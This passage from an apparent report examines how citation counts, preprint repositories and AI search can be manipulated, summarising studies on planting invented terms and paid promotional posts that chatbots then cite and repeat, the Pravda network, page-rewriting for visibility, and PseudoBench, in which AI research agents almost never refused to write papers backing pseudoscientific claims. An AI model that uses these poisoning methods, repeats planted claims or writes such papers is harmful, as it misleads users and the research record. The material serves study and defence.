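Selective indexing worked well in Scopus, a citation database that includes only journals an independent board has reviewed. When Ibrahim and colleagues compared citation counts from each researcher's best year, the five suspicious researchers had on average 96% fewer citations on Scopus than on Google Scholar. Ordinary researchers with similar careers had 43% fewer, so a curator who relied on Scopus would also ignore many legitimate citations.

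Software could also detect SCIgen reliably. arXiv screened submissions by how often common words appeared in them, and Labbé knew of no report that it had accepted a SCIgen paper. Labbé compared each suspect text with known SCIgen papers, and the publisher Springer Nature later paid for an open-source detector. But an earlier program that relied heavily on reference lists missed Antkare's papers because their reference lists were odd. All these tools looked for patterns in the text of particular generators, and text from a language model doesn't have SCIgen's patterns.

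The structure of the citations may be a more durable clue. Ibrahim and colleagues propose the c²-index, the largest number n for which n papers each cite the same researcher at least n times. In a random sample of 900 researchers, very few scored above 10, while the five suspicious researchers scored between 23 and 45. Some eminent scientists also score highly, so the team multiplies the index by the share of a researcher's citations that comes from papers that cite them at least n times. The consultant has a c²-index of 10, and all 110 citations come from papers that cite the consultant ten times, so the adjusted score is also 10. In a database of more than 200 million papers, only 485 scientists reached 5. The team warns that a pioneer might legitimately score highly, and the index reveals little about anyone with few citations. The consultant's score is still a much better reason to examine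 the Marlow Ladder papers than their number of DOIs.

Removal after a complaint was quick but incomplete. Google erased the Granada documents two days after the team publicised them, but took weeks to remove an earlier trial document that the team hadn't mentioned. Google Scholar removed Larry's citations after a week but left the fake papers that cited the company's paying clients.

Deleting a citing paper often doesn't remove its citations from the count. After Authorea deleted the invented author's papers, Google Scholar kept counting the citations in them. Of the papers that cited the five suspicious researchers, 32% were no longer on the servers that had hosted them. Someone checking a citation count may therefore be unable to find some of the papers behind it.

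### What repositories check now

arXiv used to rely on moderators who knew their fields. Singh (2025), who studies how AI affects scientific work, interviewed its founder, Paul Ginsparg, who calls this "career review". A moderator could often tell from a quick look whether an author knew the literature. Ginsparg now finds that abstracts and individual paragraphs can look reasonable in papers with enormous gaps in the argument, which only careful reading exposes. Rejection rates have climbed since 2023, and arXiv received a record 26,000 submissions in September 2025. In a test with Ginsparg's son, a chatbot took under five minutes to write a "new theory of the universe" as a formatted paper, recommend arXiv, and advise registering with an institutional email address.

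Since 31 October 2025, arXiv has posted computer science review articles and position papers only if the author can show that a journal or conference has accepted them after peer review. A computer science survey posted in 2026 therefore has an endorsement that one from 2024 might lack, although the two listings look the same. The rule doesn't cover papers that report new results. According to 404 Media, arXiv will also ban authors for a year if it catches them submitting AI-generated work.

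Zenodo covers every subject. Sharks dates Zenodo's AI policy, *What is your usage policy for generative AI for depositors?*, to 27 April 2026. The criterion is whether people did research that underlies the document, even if they used AI along the way. Depositors may use AI to edit, translate, write code or organise their own notes, but they are responsible for the result. They may not list an AI as an author, present invented data as real, or submit a paper produced only by prompting a model. Zenodo expects them to disclose substantial use of AI, but won't remove a record merely because they didn't.

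Zenodo's wider rules also exclude material that people upload mainly for promotion, such as product tutorials or documents meant to direct readers to paid consultations. This may or may not cover the eleven Marlow Ladder papers. If each ends with an invitation to hire the consultant, a moderator could easily exclude them. If they simply describe the five steps, the moderator would have to decide whether they are research, and nothing in a single paper shows that ten others repeat it. The rules also exclude journals that falsely present their contents as peer-reviewed, yet the 1,655 ghost records were still active in May, so a rule on a website is only weak evidence that a particular document complies with it.

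Smaller services have fewer options. engrXiv, an engineering preprint server with volunteer moderators, reported that submissions had risen from about 60 a month to nearly 200. It now checks more closely any papers that seem largely AI-generated and may ask independent researchers to verify their identity. The Center for Open Science, which runs OSF, says it moderates for spam but does not review quality and has no AI detection yet. It is considering adding steps to the submission process, finding ways to detect unusual user behaviour, and changing when papers become public.

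AI can now produce fluent nonsense quickly and easily, which makes all this difficult. *PseudoBench* (2026), by researchers in Shanghai and Xi'an, tested seven AI research agents on 200 pseudoscientific claims, including designs for perpetual motion machines. Each agent received a claim and supposed evidence for it, with instructions to carry out a project supporting the claim and write a paper. The agents' average times ranged from 3.5 to 14 minutes, and their rates of outright refusal ranged from 0% to 4%.

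The study's main figure, "resistance", is 100 minus the average of three scores that a judge model gave each paper, each out of 100, for quality, faithfulness to the claim, and persuasiveness. The best agent, OpenClaw, scored 84.8, 70.9 and 62.0, an average of 72.6, which gives a resistance of 27.4%. It refused 3% of the claims outright, and in 13.4% of the remaining cases it wrote a paper that abandoned or contradicted the claim, so 27.4% is not the share of claims it resisted.

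When the researchers gave the agent Codex neutral instructions, the share of papers that rejected their claim rose from 7% to 48.5%, but the quality score fell by less than one point. A paper that debunked perpetual motion looked about as professional as one that endorsed it, so a moderator could hardly tell them apart by layout, structure or figures. The agents ran on GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.7. Newer models have since overtaken both, and refusal rates may have changed, but there is little reason to expect worse formatting.

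### The removal of the Crimson Hexagonal Archive

The best-documented dispute over these rules concerns the Crimson Hexagonal Archive, the large literary project written partly for AI readers. Zenodo banned its account and removed all its records on 19 June 2026. Almost everything public about the decision comes from the archive's author, Sharks, who quotes the notice and has kept screenshots. The only other source for Zenodo's side is its general policies.

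According to the notice, Zenodo had reviewed the records and found them "substantially AI-generated without a verifiable research basis", and its decision was final. The public page gave a broader reason, "content out of scope for repository". Sharks finds the difference significant but doesn't claim it proves that Zenodo changed its mind. Both reasons could be true, since Zenodo's rules put AI-generated material without a research basis out of scope.

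Sharks mainly objects that Zenodo treated the use of AI as evidence that no research had been done. Sharks argues that a person with scholarly training directed all the work in the archive. Zenodo did not say which records it had examined or how it had chosen them. Sharks also finds it ironic that the poems, which involved no AI, were the part of the archive most likely to be out of scope, while the part that used AI was the research, which a repository exists to hold.

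Some of this is persuasive. The policy allows AI assistance, so whether the archive complied depends on what its author did, and a notice that names no records gives the author nothing specific to answer. But Sharks's finding that every category of the archive met Zenodo's rules is a self-assessment. Zenodo lists bulk submissions of AI-generated content as unacceptable, and an account that adds several documents a day, many about its own terms, gives moderators an obvious reason to look. At ten minutes each, one person would need 145 hours to review the roughly 870 works. A free repository can't do that for every large account, but it could read twenty records and name them in the notice.

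The complaint about the archive's outside contributors is harder to dismiss. Sharks says that none of them received a warning and that Zenodo gave no sign of having assessed them separately. Treating the archive as one source was reasonable when judging its claims about itself, but that doesn't settle whether a musician's recording should be removed because of somebody else's papers.

Sharks also reports that many of the DOIs' old addresses returned only a code meaning "gone", with no page to identify the document, though some had tombstone pages. A reader who follows a citation to an address without a page can't tell what the document was or why it's gone. Sharks had not checked the whole collection.

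Zenodo says it uses removed spam to improve its automatic classifier, so Sharks also worries that a mistaken removal might make similar work look more suspicious later. Sharks presents this as a hypothesis and doesn't know whether the archive was used this way. Sharks also doesn't claim that Zenodo acted because the archive studied how platforms treat texts.

The archive's text remained available to anyone choosing training data after its removal from the research repository. The full text of 993 deposits was already on a blog, and on the day of the removal Sharks published an index of the works, with a file inviting AI crawlers to read them. The removal is also poor evidence that any particular statement in the archive is false, because Zenodo says it does not judge correctness.

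### Who pays for wrong rejections

Sharks cites two complaints from other users on Zenodo's public issue tracker in early 2026. In one, a user said that an automatic spam filter had blocked the account behind a theoretical physics paper. Nobody has independently checked these complaints, but Zenodo acknowledges, in guidance quoted by Sharks, that both its automatic and its human moderation can make mistakes. engrXiv also admits that its stricter checks will catch some legitimate work.

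engrXiv's numbers give an idea of the trade-off. Suppose that 60 of its 200 monthly submissions are genuine and 140 are not. Suppose also that moderators reject 90% of the bad ones and 5% of the good ones, rates invented for the example. They would post 57 genuine papers and 14 bad ones, so about one listing in five would still be worthless, and three honest authors a month would lose their place. Stricter moderation would make a listing more informative, but would add to those three.

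The mistakes probably won't be spread evenly among researchers. If 15 of the 60 genuine papers come from people without an institution, and two of the three wrongly rejected papers are theirs, then 13% of their papers are wrongly rejected, compared with 2% of everyone else's. An independent researcher may also have no lasting public record of the work outside the repository, and no other dated evidence of having had the idea first. A professor whose preprint disappears still has a university web page, colleagues who can vouch for the work and perhaps a journal submission under way.

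Affiliation is a poor test. Singh notes that alumni and hospital accounts make institutional email an unreliable signal, and Richardson got Larry, a cat, onto ResearchGate with an email alias at a real university. A rule that asked only for such an address would exclude an unaffiliated engineer without stopping a fake account like Larry's. engrXiv is reluctant to exclude people without an affiliation because it doesn't believe that good engineering research happens only in academic facilities. An honest outsider could at least pass an identity check. Singh suggests asking all first-time authors for an endorsement from someone who can vouch for the argument. That would hold professors and outsiders to the same requirement, though outsiders would probably find it harder to meet.

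Repositories can also choose measures that are easier to reverse, such as delaying publication or adding a label. A delay makes an honest author wait a while, and a label leaves the document where readers can judge it. Zenodo already allows labels that link to peer reviews when research makes disputed claims. Banning an account and removing everything in it makes sense for 1,655 papers from journals with no publisher. When a collection is mixed and its author answers letters, the repository has time to name the records it objects to and wait for a reply.

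## Invented terms: when the author's pages are the only pages

Most promotional pages must outrank thousands of others before AI search will use them. The consultant's pages are the only ones about the Marlow Ladder, so they come first in a search for the name regardless of their quality.

A chatbot that looks for a second source just finds another page by the consultant. Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, warn that this may weaken two known defences. One filters out suspicious documents, but a page about a new term can look ordinary. The other compares independent documents, but few or none exist for a new term.

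A coined term is easy to dominate, but at first hardly anyone searches for it. Golebiewski and boyd, who introduced the idea of data voids, found that manipulators supplied content and also prompted people to search for it. After mass shootings, for instance, manipulators pushed the term "crisis actors" into public discussion so that people would look it up. The consultant also needs people to hear of the Ladder, perhaps at a conference, before anyone will ask a chatbot about it.

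On a conventional results page, readers can see when the only sources are blogs and fringe forums, with no familiar names. Guerra and colleagues argue that a chatbot's answer hides these clues, which makes a data void more dangerous than in ordinary search.

Experiments on invented terms have measured several outcomes. A chatbot may cite a page by linking to it with the answer, endorse a claim by stating it as fact, or raise the term unprompted in reply to someone who has never heard of it. The last would benefit the consultant most, because far more people ask how to tell whether a company is ready for automation than ask about the Marlow Ladder.

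### Fifty-six voids with one page each

Guerra and colleagues, at New York University Abu Dhabi, wrote 90 short invented claims and kept 56, discarding any that might cause harm and any on which ChatGPT could already find much information. They then had ChatGPT write one web page of 700 to 1,000 words for each claim, in the style of a real publication. Each page contained several markers, which were unique phrases or numbers that the team could recognise if they later appeared in an answer. One page, for example, cited an "AeroColor Safety Study 2025" by a nonexistent professor.

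The team put 20 of the pages on a website that was more than six years old. It put another 21 on new sites that it submitted to Google, and 15 on new sites that nobody submitted. After 25 days, the team asked ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about every claim in a neutral, an excited and a sceptical tone, producing 504 responses.

The planted material appeared in 156 responses, or 31%. The chatbot cited the page for something in the answer in 144 of these, used the content without a link in five, and listed the page as a source but used nothing from it in seven. None of the 15 pages on unsubmitted sites appeared, and excluding them raises the rate to 42.3%. Pages on the old website appeared in 56% of responses, and pages on the new sites that the team had submitted appeared in 29%.

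The claims covered the five kinds of data void that Golebiewski and boyd had identified. Adding up the results for the individual claims gives these totals:

| Kind of void | Example from the experiment | Responses with planted material |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking news | Small aircraft at the 2026 Singapore Airshow are always red | 44 of 90 (49%) |
| New term | "Algorithmic Sanctuary Zones", spaces with sensors and tracking switched off | 33 of 99 (33%) |
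| Outdated term | "Heart balm actions", an old kind of lawsuit, with a new meaning | 31 of 108 (29%) |
| Reworded concept | "Dual-proof login" for two-factor authentication | 29 of 108 (27%) |
| Loaded question | Why governments use 5G towers to push people to rural areas | 19 of 99 (19%) |

Coined terms did only slightly better than average, which is surprising if they are the easiest case. After adjusting for site type and other factors, the team found that their odds of success were 1.19 times the average for the five kinds, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Breaking news did much better, perhaps because search engines favour recent pages.

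A chatbot that finds nothing about a term can say so. Before the pages went online, the team asked ChatGPT about 23 of the 56 claims, and it denied 17 of them. A lack of competing pages therefore helps only if the system finds the author's page and accepts it as an answer. Three of the eleven new terms, including "Algorithmic Sanctuary Zones", had their pages on unsubmitted sites and never appeared in responses, although nobody else had written about them. The other eight each appeared at least once, and together they appeared in 33 of 72 responses (45.8%). "Mandate Skew Index", supposedly a measure of the gap between a party's votes and its power, appeared in seven of nine responses, and "Sidewalk Rule Patches" appeared in one.

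These percentages also don't show how often a chatbot would bring up "Mandate Skew Index" in a conversation about elections. Every question included the term or the claim, and the team assumed that somebody had already mentioned it to the user.

The study comes closer to measuring endorsement. Of the 149 responses that cited or used a planted page, 40 (26.8%) expressed some doubt about it, for example by noting that the claim was unverified. The other 109 gave no warning, but they may not all have endorsed the claim, since a response that only attributed a definition to the website would also count as having no warning. If the term were real, such a response might be the right answer.

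Asking sceptically offered little protection against the planted material, which appeared in 28% of responses to sceptical questions, 31% of responses to neutral ones and 34% of responses to excited ones. These differences could be chance. Scepticism did make warnings more common: they accompanied 41% of the planted material in responses to sceptical questions, compared with 16% in responses to neutral ones. Most people who look up an unfamiliar term probably ask a neutral question, so they are the least likely to get a warning.

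When the team added two phrases from the planted page to each neutral question, the share of responses with planted material rose from 31% to 39%. Someone who has just heard the consultant speak might also use the author's phrases, asking about "step four of the Marlow Ladder" and "automation readiness" in one question.

Page features that GEO studies recommend, such as statistics and an early summary, made no detectable difference. The team could rule out a doubling of the odds, but not a smaller effect. All three chatbots have changed since the experiment, so the exact rates may no longer hold.

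### Nine articles about a protocol that doesn't exist

Guerra and colleagues mostly relied on small sites of their own. In *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026) instead published on large platforms that AI search already cited. They first put 120 ordinary questions to ten AI search systems, four from the English-language web and six from the Chinese, and recorded 17,211 citations. Many of the most-cited sites let the public post. The team tried to open accounts and publish on 22 of them, and found low or moderate barriers to both on 15.

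Their main test used the "Cactus Gravity Protocol", which supposedly reduced bubble formation in spacecraft fuel tanks by 94.7%. None of the ten systems gave a substantive answer about it before the team posted nine articles on nine platforms. Within seven days, eight of the ten cited at least one of the articles, the exceptions being two Chinese systems, DeepSeek and Qwen.

Once a system had cited the protocol, it usually did so again. From the day of each system's first citation to the end of the week, 62.9% of responses cited one of the articles and 32.2% contained a marker. These rates exclude the days before the first citation and the two systems that never cited the articles, so they measure how persistent a term is after a system has found it.

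A chatbot can cite a page without repeating its content. Perplexity cited the articles in 37.1% of its responses but never reproduced a marker, while Doubao, ByteDance's chatbot, included one in 65.7% of its responses over that period. Both chatbots cited the articles, so a count of citations alone would have missed that only Doubao passed the invented facts on to its users.

The team ran the same test on an established debate, whether AI will replace junior programmers within five years. Only three systems cited the articles. After the first citation, 18.8% of responses cited an article and 3.5% contained a marker. An invented keyboard also got citations from only three systems, although nobody else had written about it. The questions were about choosing and buying a product, so existing keyboards could compete with it. Liu and colleagues note that the topics differed in several ways, so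 the comparison can't show how much of the gap came from competition. It does suggest that an invented name helps less when the question is about a whole category.

They then repeated the experiment with ten more inventions, including a toy, a bookstore, a theme park and an abstract concept. Each got three posts, and the team asked every system three questions a day for a week, which produced 2,100 responses. Of these, 32.4% cited a post and 28.8% contained a marker. Nine of the ten inventions appeared in at least one of their 210 responses. This is a generous definition of success, but even the weakest of the nine had citations in more than a fifth of its responses.

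The failure was an aroma storage box, whose name the systems seem to have misread or changed, so they searched for the wrong thing. A coined term therefore has to stay intact when the system rewrites the user's question. DeepSeek cited none of the ten inventions, although it had searched the web and cited sources for most of the ordinary questions. The study includes no explanation for this.

The "RSR mechanism", the abstract concept among the ten inventions, is probably the closest match to the Marlow Ladder. Its posts gave it a name and impressive figures, such as a 21% gain in accuracy. Six of the ten systems cited it. The posts appeared as citations in 76 of the 210 responses (36.2%), and 73 (34.8%) contained a marker. It did slightly better than the average for the ten inventions, so there is no sign that a concept is harder to plant than a product or a shop.

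#### Where the pages are and how many there are

In another test, Liu and colleagues wrote pairs of similar articles about five little-known travel destinations. They published one article from each pair on a platform that AI search often cited and the other on a platform that it rarely or never cited. The article on the frequently cited platform appeared first every time. On the best of the other platforms, a destination needed 20 articles before anything appeared. On the team's self-hosted WordPress site, 40 articles got no citations within a week.

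The destinations were real places, so other pages could compete. A week may also be too short for a new site. But the result fits the failure of Guerra and colleagues' 15 unsubmitted pages. If the consultant's glossary is on a new personal website, AI search may never use it, however many pages the site has. Neither team tested a research repository, so their results don't show whether the eleven preprints would do better.

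Liu and colleagues also tested whether more articles on one well-cited platform produced more citations. They invented six devices, such as a helmet and a motor, and published 1, 2, 5, 10, 15 or 20 articles about each. The systems cited these articles 24, 61, 65, 80, 98 and 128 times respectively, though ChatGPT and Qwen never cited any. The device with 20 articles received about five times as many citations as the device with one. This probably overstates the effect on users, since a response that cites three of the articles counts three times. Each device had a different number of articles, so differences between the devices may explain some of the increase.

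The team removed the Cactus Gravity Protocol articles after 11 days, but Doubao was still citing them when the test ended four days later. An author who corrects or withdraws a page can't assume that a chatbot's answers will change at once.

#### A $14 purchase

People can also pay for this. Liu and colleagues found 13 companies that advertised GEO services, and bought the cheapest option from one vendor for $14. They asked the vendor to promote PedoSAT, an imaging technique they had invented. Ten AI search systems and three ordinary search engines had previously found nothing about it. They paid at 18:16, and by 18:44 the vendor had placed 13 posts on five platforms, using accounts that had previously posted about unrelated businesses. At 19:44, Doubao cited one of the posts and repeated its invented details.

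This was a single purchase, and one system cited the posts, so it can't show how often such services work. But it does show that a term can go from not existing to appearing in an answer with citations in an hour and a half, for less than the price of many books. Most readers would also take thirteen posts from several accounts on five platforms for thirteen sources, though all of them had the same origin. Nothing in the answer revealed that somebody had paid for the posts.

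Liu and colleagues measured citations and markers, but not endorsement, and they didn't test whether answers persuaded anyone. They also don't report separately whether any system mentioned an invention the question hadn't named. Only the next experiment offers evidence of that.

### Bixonimania

In early 2024, Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team invented a disease called bixonimania. Its symptoms were sore eyes and discoloured eyelids, and its supposed cause was blue light from screens. The team published two blog posts and two preprints, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, which draws on an April 2026 Nature report.

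The preprints were written so that anyone reading them with any care would spot the hoax. The lead author's name translates as "lying loser", the acknowledgements thanked colleagues on the Starship Enterprise, and at least one preprint stated that the entire paper was made up.

In April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot described bixonimania as "an intriguing and relatively rare condition". Google's Gemini attributed it to excessive blue light exposure, and ChatGPT advised users on whether their symptoms matched it. These answers count as endorsement because they treat the disease as real. But they are individual examples, and neither Smithsonian magazine nor Osmanovic Thunström reports how often chatbots gave such answers.

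Some answers are also weaker evidence than they look, because a chatbot can make up a reply about a nonexistent disease without having found anything. Copilot's sentence contains nothing specific to the hoax, whereas Gemini's answer is better evidence because it includes the invented cause. Before publishing anything, Guerra's and Liu's teams both checked what chatbots answered. Neither account of bixonimania mentions such a check.

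It is also unclear how information about the disease reached the chatbots. In an interview for Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Osmanovic Thunström mainly attributes this to training on Common Crawl. But the first preprint went online on 26 April 2024 and the second in May, and developers usually stop collecting training data months before they release a model. The April answers therefore probably came from live web search, and any from before the 26th can't have come from the preprints. Later answers could have come from either training data or search.

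In one part of the experiment, Osmanovic Thunström described the symptoms to the chatbot without naming the disease. It first suggested conjunctivitis and allergies. After she ruled these out and mentioned spending a lot of time in front of a screen and thinking about blue-light glasses, it suggested other conditions, such as hyperpigmentation, and eventually bixonimania.

So a chatbot can raise an invented term that the user hasn't mentioned, but here it did so only after the user had rejected the common explanations and supplied the invented disease's supposed cause. The equivalent for the Marlow Ladder would be a manager turning down several established frameworks and then asking for a scale with five steps. The interview doesn't include the number of such conversations or in how many the chatbot raised bixonimania. The 31% and 62.9% from the other experiments don't apply here, because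 the users in those already had a name or a claim to ask about.

#### A citation from real researchers

The disease also entered the medical literature. In November 2024, dermatologists at an Indian medical institute published a study of 250 patients with dark circles around the eyes, *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2024), in the peer-reviewed journal Cureus. The paper cited one of the preprints and, according to Osmanovic Thunström, described bixonimania as an emerging condition.

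She believes this made language models treat the disease as more credible. That is plausible, since a system that looked for a second source would now find one in a journal, but she gives no comparison of answers before and after the citation. The dermatologists had no stake in bixonimania, but they had taken the claim from the preprint, so a curator who counted their paper as an independent source would have counted the same invention twice.

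The journal's editor retracted the study on 30 March 2026, sixteen months after publication. The notice, *Retraction* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2026), attributes the decision to three irrelevant references, including one to a fictitious disease. The study's authors disagree with the retraction.

The preprint server has also removed both preprints, and several chatbots began to give correct answers after the press coverage. Anyone who looks up bixonimania now finds magazine articles and an encyclopedia entry about the hoax, but few coined terms get enough attention for other people to write about them.

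### Flooding the web or filling gaps

If one page is sometimes enough, it isn't obvious why anyone would publish thousands. Researchers have debated this in the case of the Pravda network, a group of Kremlin-linked websites that produced more than 3.6 million articles in a single year, according to Danet's *LLM Grooming* (2025). Danet argues that the network has measurably contaminated major Western models through "LLM grooming", which means flooding the web with claims so that language models will absorb or retrieve them.

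The best-known evidence came from NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation. In March 2025, it reported that leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33% of their answers to relevant questions. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, criticise this figure because NewsGuard did not publish its full set of questions or its rules for classifying answers. They also object that the questions were obscure and that NewsGuard counted answers that flagged a claim as disinformation together with answers that repeated it.

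They ran their own test in April 2025 with ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok. Of their 13 questions, five came from NewsGuard, three concerned well-known false claims that reputable media had already debunked, and five closely followed very specific stories that appeared only on Pravda sites, such as claims about biological laboratories in Armenia. They asked each chatbot every question four times in Manchester and four times in Bern, which gave 416 responses.

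Only 21 responses (5%) supported a false claim, and 34 (8%) referred to a Pravda site. All 34 were answers to the ten narrow questions, where about one response in nine referred to such a site. None of the 96 responses about the three widely debunked claims did. The team concludes that chatbots cite these sites when they can't find anything better, and that the volume of the network's output has not given it a general influence over chatbots.

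Citing a Pravda link also didn't usually mean endorsing the claim. Only four responses used a Pravda link to support a false claim. In most of the other 30, the chatbot warned that the claim was unverified or linked it to disinformation, though about a third presented the site as one side of "conflicting reports". Copilot produced nearly all the Pravda links, while Gemini was the most likely to support false claims. At least 17 of the 21 responses that supported a false claim did so without relying on a Pravda link, so counting links would have missed most of them.

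The study is less decisive about flooding. The team reasons that successful flooding would make Pravda sites appear in answers to all kinds of questions, but flooding would also produce the pattern they found, because a network that publishes millions of articles creates pages on thousands of obscure subjects. An analysis published by Ridl argues that the results don't contradict NewsGuard's broader finding, since propaganda does best where there is little else to read. Lawfare likewise describes saturation as a way of exploiting data voids. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025), an investigation by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, notes earlier research suggesting that hostile states may target such voids on purpose.

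The test also can't separate the effects of training from those of retrieval. All four chatbots could search the web and decided for themselves when to do so, according to the *Additional methodological details appendix* (2025). A low rate of Pravda citations therefore doesn't rule out an effect on what models learn in training. Testing for that effect needs different experiments. The team calls its study preliminary, and 13 questions on one day can't cover everything the network publishes.

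The two explanations are fairly compatible. Guerra and colleagues showed that one page can be enough to fill a void, so nobody needs a million articles to influence the answer to one obscure question. Publishing a million articles would still help somebody who wanted to fill as many voids as possible or didn't know which question people would ask next. To find out whether volume has an effect of its own, researchers would need to vary the number of pages on the same subject. Liu and colleagues came close with six devices, but they used a different device for each number of articles.

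For a coined term, there is hardly anything to dispute, because the author creates the void and then fills it. Such a void is harder to fix than the ones Alyukov and colleagues studied. They recommend more support for journalism and research, so that reliable pages exist on neglected subjects. Reporters have good reason to check a story about biological laboratories, but no reason to check the Marlow Ladder unless it becomes popular, so the consultant's pages may remain the only ones for years. Alyukov and colleagues also suggest that search engines mark a query as a data void and pass the warning to the chatbot. This would work even then, because the chatbot could tell the user that almost nobody else has written about the term.

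## Promotional pages that compete with other sources

When a question doesn't mention the Marlow Ladder by name, the consultant's pages compete with everyone else's. Most commercial promotion is in this position. Competing bicycle makers or software firms, for example, all want to appear in answers to people who haven't chosen a brand yet.

A promotional page can fail because the search doesn't find it, because the model doesn't use it, or because the answer cites it but still recommends someone else. Most studies measure only one or two of these outcomes, which partly explains why their results disagree.

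### The first GEO experiment

Aggarwal and colleagues, who introduced the term GEO, tested whether rewriting a page would give it a larger part in a generated answer. They collected 10,000 questions, set aside 1,000 for testing, and saved the text of the top five Google results for each. GPT-3.5 generated an answer with citations from all five pages. The team then picked one page at random, had a language model rewrite it in one of nine ways, and generated the answer again.

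On a conventional results page, a site's visibility is more or less its rank. An answer may give one source a whole paragraph and another half a sentence, so the team defined the visibility of a source c in a response r as:

Imp(c, r) = Σ |s| · e^(−pos(s)/|S|) ÷ Σ |s|

The first sum covers the sentences that cite c, and the second covers every sentence in the response. |s| is the number of words in a sentence, pos(s) is its position, and |S| is the number of sentences. Sources that share a sentence split its words equally. The exponential term gives early sentences more weight because people are more likely to read them. The team then rescaled the scores so that they add up to 100% across all the sources in a response.

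If an answer has four sentences of equal length, each citing a different page, then each page accounts for 25% of the words. With the sentences numbered from 1 to 4, their weights are 0.78, 0.61, 0.47 and 0.37, so the page cited in the first sentence gets 35% of the visibility and the page cited in the last gets 17%.

With five sources, an average page should get about 20% of the answer, and the unmodified pages got 19.3%. Adding quotations raised this to 27.2%, adding statistics to 25.2%, polishing the prose to 24.7%, and adding citations to 24.6%. The gain from quotations, the largest, was 41% in relative terms but only 7.9 percentage points. Stuffing the page with words from the question, an old search-engine trick, lowered visibility to 17.7%. In a smaller test on Perplexity, quotations raised visibility from 24.1% to 29.1%.

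The shares always add up to 100%, so a page can gain visibility only if others lose it. When the team added citations to all five pages at once, visibility rose by 115.1% for the page Google had ranked fifth and fell by 30.3% for the page it had ranked first. Aggarwal and colleagues see this as an opportunity for small publishers, who struggle to reach the top of search results, but it could also help pages that rank low because they are worse.

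The formula also doesn't measure whether the added material is true. In one of the paper's examples, the visibility of a page about robots at work rose by 65.5% after the rewriting model inserted "a staggering 70% increase in robotic involvement in the last decade" without naming a source.

### When the page has to be found first

In this experiment, the rewritten page stayed among the five regardless of how its text changed. A real search engine might rank the new version too low for the model to read it.

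Wu, Zhong and colleagues (2025) used the same setup to test AutoGEO in *What Generative Search Engines Like and How to Optimize Web Content Cooperatively*. In AutoGEO, a language model compares pages that were prominent in answers with pages that weren't, derives rules from the differences, and rewrites other pages to follow those rules. For research questions answered by Gemini, the rewritten page's visibility rose from 20.2% to 43.8%. The paper's headline figure, an average improvement of 35.99%, is smaller because it compares AutoGEO's two versions with the best earlier rewriting method instead of an unmodified page.

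*SAGEO Arena* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) made rewritten pages compete for a place among the sources instead of guaranteeing them one. The team built a complete search system with 171,003 web pages and 2,700 questions. One program retrieved up to 100 passages by matching words, another reordered them, and GPT-5 mini wrote an answer from the top ten. The team then picked a page that had reached the top ten, rewrote its main text without reference to the question, put it back in the collection and ran the search again. They tested ten rewriting methods this way, including AutoGEO.

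| Share of questions for which the page was | Before rewriting | After rewriting, average of ten methods | After rewriting with AutoGEO |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the first 20 retrieved | 58% | 53% | 37% |
| In the top ten given to the model | 100% | 84% | 58% |
| Cited in the answer | 50% | 47% | 39% |

The method that doubled a page's visibility when its place among the sources was guaranteed made the page about a fifth less likely to be cited when it had to compete for that place. The two results are compatible, since a rewritten page may get more space in an answer whenever the search selects it, but a publisher needs the page both to be selected and to get space in the answer.

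Some of the damage occurred because rewriting replaced ordinary words such as "eating" with phrases like "alimentary routines", which few people would search for. AutoGEO also made pages much longer, so the words that matched the question made up a smaller share of the text.

The test probably exaggerates the harm, though. Every page started in the top ten, so it could only stay there or drop out, and this partly biases the citation rate too. Retrieval by matching words is also unusually sensitive to rewording. When Kim and colleagues used a retriever that compares meanings, AutoGEO's loss at the retrieval stage shrank from 36% to 2%. Their own method, which rewrites titles and descriptions as well as the main text and takes each stage into account, raised the citation rate from 50% to 58%. This suggests that optimisation can work, but with much smaller gains than earlier tests implied. Shopping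 was the only one of nine subject areas in which every method they compared made citation less likely.

#### Small edits and large ones

The gains can be small even when the edited document is guaranteed a place in the list. *C-SEO Bench* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2025) also kept the list of documents fixed, but measured how early an answer cited the edited one, using more than 1,900 questions in six areas, including retail, video games and news. Only three of 54 cases showed a statistically significant improvement with GPT-4o mini, and none did with Claude 3.5 Haiku.

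The most successful edit, a summary for language models at the top of the document, moved retail products up an average of 0.36 places. It left 61% of them where they were and moved about 13% down. Putting the unedited document first in the list the model read moved it up 2.77 places. This fits Chen and Koudas's finding that ChatGPT was far more likely to cite the pages it ranked first.

Adding statistics, one of the best methods in the original GEO experiment, moved pages down by about half a place on general web questions. Puerto and colleagues attribute the conflicting results to the different measures, since an answer can devote more words to a page without citing it any earlier. The two experiments also used different models.

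The retail test also covered what happens when competitors make the same edits. The model chose five products from ten. The first seller to adopt a method gained the most, and the average gain fell towards zero as the other nine adopted it. The consultant might therefore benefit from a trick for a few months, until other consultants adopt it too.

At the other extreme, Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Output Rankings in LLM-Based Search via Generative Engine Optimization*, took the last product in a list of ten from Amazon and added text tuned to change a model's ranking. Across four models, the best version of this text put the product in the top five in 91.4% of trials, compared with none before. A model's ranking can evidently be very sensitive to text that it is certain to read. But the product was already on the list, so the result doesn't show how often a seller could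 get a product onto it.

### Thirty-four real pages

*Self-Promotional Content Works—Until It Backfires (AI SEO Experiment)* (Makosiewicz, 2026) describes a test in which Ahrefs, a search-marketing company, published 34 rankings, reviews and opinion pieces on five websites. Some promoted Ahrefs Evolve, a new conference, and others promoted Brand Radar, a tool that tracks how AI systems mention brands. Makosiewicz analysed 9,886 answers that ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity and Copilot gave between 7 February and 31 May 2026.

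In the six days before the first pages went live on 13 February, Makosiewicz recorded which assistants mentioned each brand in reply to which questions. The conference later appeared in 72 combinations of assistant and question where it had been absent, and 82% of these new mentions came in answers that cited one of the promotional pages. For the Ahrefs tools, only 6% of new mentions did. Assistants already had plenty of other people's pages about Ahrefs, so a few more from the company made little difference.

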